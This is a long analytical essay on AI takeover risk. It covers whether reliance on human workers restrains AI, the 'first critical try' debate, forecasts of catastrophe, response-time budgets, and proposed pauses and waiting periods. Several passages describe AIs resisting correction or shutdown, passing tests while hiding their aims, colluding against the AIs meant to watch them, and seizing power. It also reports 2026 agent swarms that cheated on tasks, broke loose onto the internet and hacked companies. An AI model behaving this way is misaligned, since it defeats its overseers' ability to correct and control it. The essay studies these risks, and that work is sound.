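People who keep AI running could also refuse to work. Samsung's employees used that leverage in 2026, when they threatened to strike and won a share of the company's profits. Saleem estimates that each worker in the memory business could receive about $400,000 this year. Lee argued more generally in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023) that people should stay firmly in control of power plants, factories and weapons, and be cautious about introducing robots that AI might one day use against them.

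But Saleem also presents Samsung's automation plan as a way to escape the union's leverage, and TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) gives the same motive. The more power workers have, the more an employer gains by replacing them. No single company has much reason to keep human workers for humanity's sake, so competition could remove this safeguard without any AI plotting it. If chipmakers are openly teaching AI to run their factories, an AI practising chip manufacture will also look like ordinary business, which would weaken the warning that AI Impacts hopes for.

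A strike would be harder to organise against an AI than against Samsung. Workers in many countries, with many different employers, would have to know that something was wrong and agree on what to do. Some couldn't stop serving the AI without hurting other people, because the grid that supplies a data centre also supplies hospitals.

Many people might keep working for the money. In a discussion on Understanding AI, a reader argued that AI of roughly human ability, working much faster than people and in millions of copies, could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Replies pointed out that physical tests take time however fast AI thinks, and that a company would become suspicious if a stranger kept asking its staff odd questions. These are good reasons to expect trouble with unusual projects, but they don't apply to routine work. Power station staff already turn up every day for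 their wages, and most don't know which customers use the electricity.

Even if AI needed people, it might treat them badly, as slave owners did the people they depended on. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, so she warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it could get by with those who were willing or coerced, and everyone else would have lost their bargaining power.

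The argument from survival also assumes that the AI would act prudently. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader worried about a system capable enough to do great harm but not to protect its own interests. Such a system might wreck the networks it relied on and find out only later that nobody was left to repair them. The reader suspected that this could become possible sooner than a well-planned takeover because it takes less ability.

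AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to seek power. Dependence on people therefore gives the most protection against an AI that plans far ahead, but such an AI could also wait, cooperating with people until it no longer needed them. Another LessWrong reader expected even a greedy AI to keep some people around for a time, possibly generations, because that would be the easiest way to become self-sufficient.

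None of this restrains people who use AI to do harm. Lee expects some AI systems to behave badly because they do what their creators want, and those creators may be criminals, terrorists or governments. These creators can do the physical work and pay for the electricity, so their AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient or have goals of its own. Lee recommends guarding against them by running the controls of critical infrastructure on separate networks, with human staff on site. This would be worth doing even if no AI ever turned against people.

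## Why some mistakes might be impossible to correct

People usually make dangerous technology safer by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that this approach can't work for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Superintelligence may be such a risk. Its need for human labour might restrain it, but only until it could do without people or make them obey.

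### The argument for having only one chance

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could prevent people from correcting it.
2. Tests on weaker systems may not predict how a superintelligence would behave.
3. The first serious failure may therefore be the last.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument that people might be unable to correct a mistake in building a superintelligence. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Bostrom thinks "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. An AI whose only aim was to maximise a factory's output would have a reason to do this even if it hated no one, because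 letting people change its aim would reduce output.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focus on the second premise in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into the time before AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Developers can safely make mistakes only in the first period, but what they learn has to hold in the second. Their online supplement, quoted in a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, imagines someone who wants to make a colleague called Bob dictator of a country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave perfectly in the town because the people there are watching and can still refuse him the job, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

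When a test pilot crashes, other pilots and engineers can learn from the failure and carry on. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a failed test of superintelligence could also kill the people who would learn from it.

None of this shows how likely a failure is. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

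### What a "first critical try" is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to make the idea of a single chance more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Alignment means giving AI the aims its makers intend. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since someone who dies of poisoning can't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as with the first moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones.

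For Carlsmith, the important moment is when AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what AI chooses to do. This could happen in four ways:

| What would be enough to disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
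| Several AIs acting together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Many AIs seizing power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard, because cutting off their communication would not be enough |
| Many AIs seizing power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over, and that they might succeed. But the only way to restrain a very powerful AI may be to use other powerful AIs. A bank might need one to defend it against an AI hacker, and an army might need one to face another army's AI. Together, these AIs could become strong enough to take over.

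AIs might also try to seize power at the same time without having agreed to. A war could give many of them a better chance of succeeding, or one AI's attempt could prompt others to join in.

AI agents have already coordinated in ways their developers did not want. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents at OpenAI that worked together in summer 2026 to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access. Those agents were nowhere near able to take over the world, but their coordination makes it harder to assume that AIs assigned to watch one another will stay independent.

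### How much people can learn from weaker AI

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, gave an influential reply to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. If AI improves gradually, he thought, people can use each generation's failures to anticipate problems with the next.

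In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky answers that people can learn a great deal and still not learn enough. NASA had flown earlier space probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it still lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, and no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. A reader of the essay compares the dispute to a couple wondering if they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, a question that can't be answered by pointing out that paintings bring in money.

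Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the essay that the disagreement is about quantities, and that examples from spaceflight can't settle it. Marks sees some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and thinks work with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose AI passes through five dangerous generations, and the first carries a 10% risk of permanent catastrophe:

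| What happens to the risk | Chance of catastrophe over five generations |
|---|---|
| It halves each time, because people learn faster than the danger grows | 18% |
| It stays at 10% | 41% |
| It rises by half each time, because the danger grows faster than people learn | 81% |

An alignment researcher in the *Non-review* discussion expects people to learn quickly. The researcher predicts many generations of Bob, each with a little more responsibility than the last. A surprise at the end would require every generation to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher finds this highly unlikely, and thinks that if things go wrong, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all".

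Others in the discussion replied that a clever AI would not reveal its aims by attempting a takeover that was bound to fail. Even if developers improved their monitoring after every visible failure, the decisive test would come only once an AI could succeed at a takeover. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, grants that this would be a new situation but questions whether it would differ in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too.

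The events of 2026 support both sides. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, got onto the internet soon after, and were hacking other companies by July. So warning signs did appear long before AI could kill everyone. But OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that things had been much worse than the company had implied. People can't learn from a warning they don't know about. The agents were also too weak to win, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a stronger AI would wait until it could.

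Larger warnings may come too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such a disaster happened, the median expert saw an even chance that it would come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies only about a 16% chance overall of a disaster by 2031. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, as some forecasters expect, the critical try could easily come before a disaster that would have made governments take the risk seriously.

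### Where Christiano stands after the November 2026 lectures

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". He thinks the chance is about even if development continues as fast as possible.

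Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but it would still count as a takeover if nobody did.

Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The subtitle of Wells's article turns this into the stronger claim that AI will "probably kill most of us". An AI accident could be the most likely cause of a person's death and still have a probability well below 50%, if every other cause were less likely.

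In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published a few days later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three without a slowdown. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence developed without a slowdown would lead to a takeover at least 30% of the time.

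In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without limiting the estimate to three years. The main change since then is the timing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the world Christiano describes remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, except for how soon it might come.

Christiano still thinks people can learn from weaker systems. According to Patel's summary, he expects that grading AI's work better and stopping it from gaming its grades will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. In his 2022 reply, he counted on a series of gradual steps, which he now expects AI to take much faster.

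### Modest measures and overlapping safeguards

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but rejects the view that humanity is doomed if powerful AI comes soon. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes three ways people might avoid catastrophe. Researchers might learn to read what is happening inside an AI. Developers might build AI with narrow, short-term aims, which would give it little reason to seize power. Or they might use AIs to check other AIs' work. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argued that fairly basic measures, together with some luck, had a decent chance of being enough.

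Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) similarly proposes catching and fixing misaligned AI even if nobody has solved alignment. It compares the safeguards to bowling lane bumpers, which let a child hit some pins without aiming well.

Optimists and pessimists often seem to calculate the risk differently. Pessimists may think safety requires many things to go right. A company has to choose the right aims, train the AI to have them, notice if it is pretending, keep it from being stolen, and so on, while its rivals do the same. If there are ten such steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Optimists see each safeguard as another chance to stop a disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only once in a thousand times.

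| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all of them necessary | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| Three independent safeguards, any one of them enough | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a 5% chance that something disables them all | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 | 5.1% |

A small chance that the safeguards all fail from a shared cause makes failure about 50 times as likely. Adding a fourth safeguard would then reduce the risk only from 5.1% to 5.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

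Yudkowsky also cites the Viking 1 lander, where a single error both caused a fault and disabled the means of fixing it. Engineers could send the lander new software from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

Safeguards on AI could fail together. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might use that ability to pass a laboratory test, a simulated attack and a trial period. If a company used copies of one model both to do the work and to check it, the copies checking the work might share the aims of those doing it. Commercial pressure could lead a company to shorten every test at once.

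Theft is another possible shared cause. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a thief ran a stolen model, the developer's monitoring would no longer protect anyone, and the developer would find it much harder to slow down. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take at least months. He admits few people share this view.

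Shared causes have the opposite effect on a chain of necessary steps. If one careful organisation handles all ten steps, success at one makes success at the others more likely. In the extreme case, where the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten succeed is 95% instead of 60%.

Catastrophe may also need several things to happen. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six conditions, each assuming the ones before it:

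| Condition | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
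| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Long chains of steps tend to give low probabilities for the final outcome, so the result depends partly on whether the author lists the steps needed for safety or for disaster. Neither list is wrong in itself, but it matters whether a single event, such as a theft or a race between companies, could change several of the probabilities at once.

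Yudkowsky distrusts plans in which AIs restrain one another, which he compares to hoping that several poisons will neutralise each other. If nobody can align any of the AIs, he expects them to make a deal with each other that leaves people out.

### Whether small errors in an AI's values would matter

The one-chance argument is about whether people could correct an error, which is separate from how much harm the error would do. An AI that nobody could correct would do little harm if its values were close enough to right. Badly wrong values would do less harm if people could change them the next day. The margin for error is smallest if errors are both permanent and very harmful.

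Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that small errors in an AI's values would do great damage. In one of his examples, an AI that understood everything people value except variety might design a future that replays the single best experience forever. He has also compared getting values 90% right to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

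In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill make a related claim about human choices as well as AI. They argue that a future close to the best achievable one is a narrow target. A society could be rich, peaceful and free but treat digital minds badly, or waste most of the resources within its reach. If the value of a future depends on several factors multiplied together, a few moderate mistakes can greatly reduce it. With five factors each at 80% of their best level, the future would have about 33% (0.8⁵) of the best achievable value.

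*No Easy Eutopia* compares possible futures with the best one people could achieve, so a world might lose two-thirds of its potential value and still be far better than today's. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's claim and still expect life after superintelligence to be very pleasant. Yudkowsky, by contrast, worries that AI with slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing worth having, and probably no people.

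One objection to Yudkowsky's claim is that nobody has to write down human values one by one, because AI can learn them from what people have written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call whether to trust the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection or those that a typical person would reach. But as his title makes clear, he doesn't expect today's success to carry over automatically. Yudkowsky answers the objection by saying that a superintelligence would certainly understand human values but might not share them.

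Another objection is that AI may not need complete values if it reliably accepts correction. Christiano suggested in 2017 that there might be a fair amount of room for error in this goal, since an AI that mostly wanted to stay correctable would help people fix its remaining faults. If so, the phone number is a poor comparison, because a nearly correct number doesn't help the caller find the right one. But this depends on the AI remaining correctable as it becomes more capable, which the one-chance argument gives reason to doubt.

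The economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would also apply to human generations, since each ends up with values its ancestors did not choose. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, adds that if training reveals nothing about an AI's later goals, no gradual learning or correction is possible. The comparison with children has limits, since they inherit human brains and receive a human upbringing. Still, it gives anyone who thinks every change in values is a disaster a reason to say how much change would be acceptable.

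MacAskill's narrow target also depends on a disputed view of value. If extra resources matter less and less once everyone has a good life, many different futures could be almost as good as the best one. Groups with different values might also trade. A group that cared about wilderness could keep the forests, while a group that wanted as many happy people as possible could settle elsewhere, and both could get most of what they wanted.

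### What the estimates of catastrophe measure

Published estimates of catastrophe range from well under 1% to almost certain. They describe different events, over different periods and under different assumptions.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. When it asked another group about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference comes from the wording or from who answered. The averages for the different versions of the question were higher than the medians, between about 14% and 19%, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

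The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about human extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, but did not include disempowerment. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century as near 3%, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

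In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid case, AI can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Forecast | Outcome | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
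| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
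| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years, at full speed | About 50% |

The panel's risk estimate for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. An expert who considered slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the 2100 risk at 6%. The relative difference is larger for 2030, when the estimated risk is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

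The sources also differ on which outcomes count. Christiano and AI Impacts would count a bloodless takeover, but the tournament and the panel would not. The panel would count a war that killed a billion people if AI caused it, even if nobody lost control of any AI.

The difference in wording doesn't explain the whole gap. If only half of the takeovers Christiano fears would kill more than 10% of humanity, the chance of such a takeover within a year would still be 5%, five times what the panel's median expert gave for the whole period to 2030 under rapid progress. The panel answered before METR's November report on Anthropic, which Christiano cites as one reason for his alarm. But Christiano and the panel also seem to disagree about what would happen once such AI existed.

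Small probabilities are hard to state reliably. Members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at a few per cent when the tournament's organisers asked for a percentage, but at less than one in a million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Experts have probably thought harder about the question, but nobody can check their answers against a record of past extinctions.

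The word "catastrophic" has to be read with the same care. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. If those risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophic outcomes would be at least 85%. The experts presumably meant events far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

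Some people who work on AI safety give high estimates of the risk even though they criticize the one-chance argument. Shlegeris doubts that the critical try must be very different from earlier ones, but estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes this alongside Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also calls a takeover plausible, but rejects the probability of over 98% that it attributes to Yudkowsky.

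The tournament's experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading one another, but hardly changed their estimates. On the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a larger one.

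## How much time there might be to notice and fix a mistake

A small disaster can lead people to prevent a larger one only if they still have time to act. For many mistakes, they have almost unlimited time. If a household robot drops plates, its maker can still recall it a year later, because broken plates do no permanent harm. With an AI that is becoming superintelligent, people may have only until the point of no return to fix a fault.

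### A budget in months

With a deadline, the margin for error becomes a time budget:

time to spare = (time from the first detectable sign to the point of no return) − (time to recognise the problem, agree on a repair and complete it)

Suppose the first sign of a mistake appears 12 months before it is too late to fix. If people take three months to recognise the problem and six to fix it, they have three months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the 12 months shrink to six, and people who still need nine months are three months short.

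| | Original pace | AI progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to point of no return | 12 months | 6 months |
| Recognising the problem | 3 months | 3 months |
| Agreeing on a repair and completing it | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time to spare | 3 months | −3 months |

In this example, there is no spare time left if AI progress speeds up by just a third. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is a much larger speedup.

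Nobody knows the real numbers. The first row depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, and forecasts range from months to decades. It also depends on how early the first sign appears, so better monitoring could add months to the time available without slowing AI down.

### How long people take to respond

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long a response takes. OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, and outsiders learned how serious this was in August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development because a swarm of these agents had carried out an attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic announced its first waiting period on 30 November, almost seven months after the first agents broke loose. It lasts 14 days and applies to one company.

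Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be 10 to 16 months after the first agents broke loose, and nearly seven of those months had passed by the end of November. Such an attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but people could probably still recover from it.

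Governments have been slower than companies. In September, large developers supported Amodei's call for a slowdown while policymakers struggled to agree, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He has also recommended starting with transparency laws, which would give lawmakers the evidence to write stricter ones later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimates.

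Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why faster technology doesn't make institutions faster. It describes what would happen if the scientific and political events of 1925 to 2025 were squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The compression would matter because people couldn't think and negotiate ten times faster too, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only 100 minutes a day.

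The missile crisis is also evidence that governments can act within days when their leaders agree that there is an emergency. With AI, they may spend most of the available time deciding whether there is an emergency. Problems are getting harder to recognise because AI models increasingly detect signs that people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be of good behaviour outside the test.

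### How long a leading company can wait

A company that finds a serious fault can stop work to fix it, but its rivals may keep going. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls such a pause burning a lead. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to "a small number of months".

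The American lead over China seems to be shrinking. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, after an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. These percentages don't translate directly into months. They also leave out unreleased models, where American companies may be further ahead.

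With a four-month lead, a company in the example could spend three months recognising the problem and one month fixing it before a rival caught up. The rival might then build an equally dangerous system without the fix. The first company could publish its fix, but the rival would have to be willing to use it.

Faster progress can shorten or lengthen a company's lead. If every company doubles its speed, a four-month lead shrinks to two months, because the rival covers the same distance in half the time. If AI speeds up only the leader's research, the lead grows and the leader can wait longer without being overtaken.

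### Amodei's waiting period

A law that applied to every company would reduce this pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development overall. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

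Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move staff to security work and helped it fix over 18,000 security issues. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but the postponement is one of the few public examples of what a company has done with extra time.

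A 60-day waiting period would apply to each new frontier model, so the waits would add up. But research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so each wait would delay superintelligence by less than its full length. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

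The wait also lets testers examine a model before it influences its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to enforce the wait. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of one exact version of the model, and use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The auditor could use the hash to check that the company had not swapped in a different version. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some faults, such as those in swarms of agents or in models with long memories, take longer to appear. The post also cites a stricter proposal from the AI Futures Project to allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

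In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Others may not accept even that small a slowdown. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

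### Plan A and a full pause

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence for much longer, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to Axios' *First look*, the plan relies on a slowdown that each country can verify. AI companies would publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, so that none of them gained too much power.

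Plan A would improve every part of the time budget. The slowdown would delay the point of no return, and openness would help outsiders recognise problems sooner. Governments could also respond faster because they would already have an agreement, rather than having to negotiate one during an emergency.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that the plan seems to need political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028. The group's November forecast puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so their agreement might come too late. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in the danger would leave AI companies in private hands. The group acknowledges the political obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China, but still thinks it should recommend what would work.

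Yudkowsky and Soares would go further, with a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it and on research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, though Bostrom thinks they want to build superintelligence eventually. Amodei, who runs a company that depends on selling AI, thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely.

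A pause could leave people with less time to notice and fix mistakes later. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained large models, the first company to resume might leap ahead, with few weaker systems built first in which people could find problems. A secret project would also gain more from breaking the pause if everyone else had stopped.

The table applies each proposal to the earlier example, in which people were three months short. It assumes the whole delay comes after the first sign of trouble.

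| Proposal | Time added | Result in the example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Nearly 2 months short | Rivals don't wait; some faults take longer to appear |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | About 1 month to spare | Congress doesn't act; foreign rivals catch up |
| Plan A | About 10 years | Almost 10 years to spare | No agreement in time; secret projects |
| Full pause | As long as it holds | Depends on its length | Secret projects; a sudden leap when it ends |

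### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, delaying it would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived. But delay could also save lives by making human extinction less likely. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would save as many lives |
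|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 percentage points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 percentage points |

The comparison overstates the harm of delay, because superintelligence would not end all deaths on the day it arrived. New treatments would still have to be tested, manufactured and distributed. The comparison also leaves out everyone who might be born later, and including them would make even a small reduction in extinction risk worth a long delay. But if only people alive today are counted, a 3% risk would not justify a ten-year delay, even one that removed the risk completely.

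A delay could also concentrate power. A national pause might exempt military work, which would move AI development out of public view and make it easier for a small group to use AI in a coup. Bostrom also warns that a global ban might need a powerful enforcement system that could become totalitarian. Racing has a similar danger, since the winner could gain far more power than anyone else. Plan A aims to avoid both dangers by keeping several developers in business and letting outsiders inspect their work.

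Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. He adds that a temporary pause could become permanent, because leaders might prefer to leave the dangerous decision to their successors.

### When Bostrom would launch

Writers have often compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because everyone alive today will eventually die without a new treatment for ageing.

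His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

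The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and *r* is how fast safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than the 2.5% chance of dying that year.

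| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait if the risk is 5% now | Best wait if it is 20% now | Best wait if it is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

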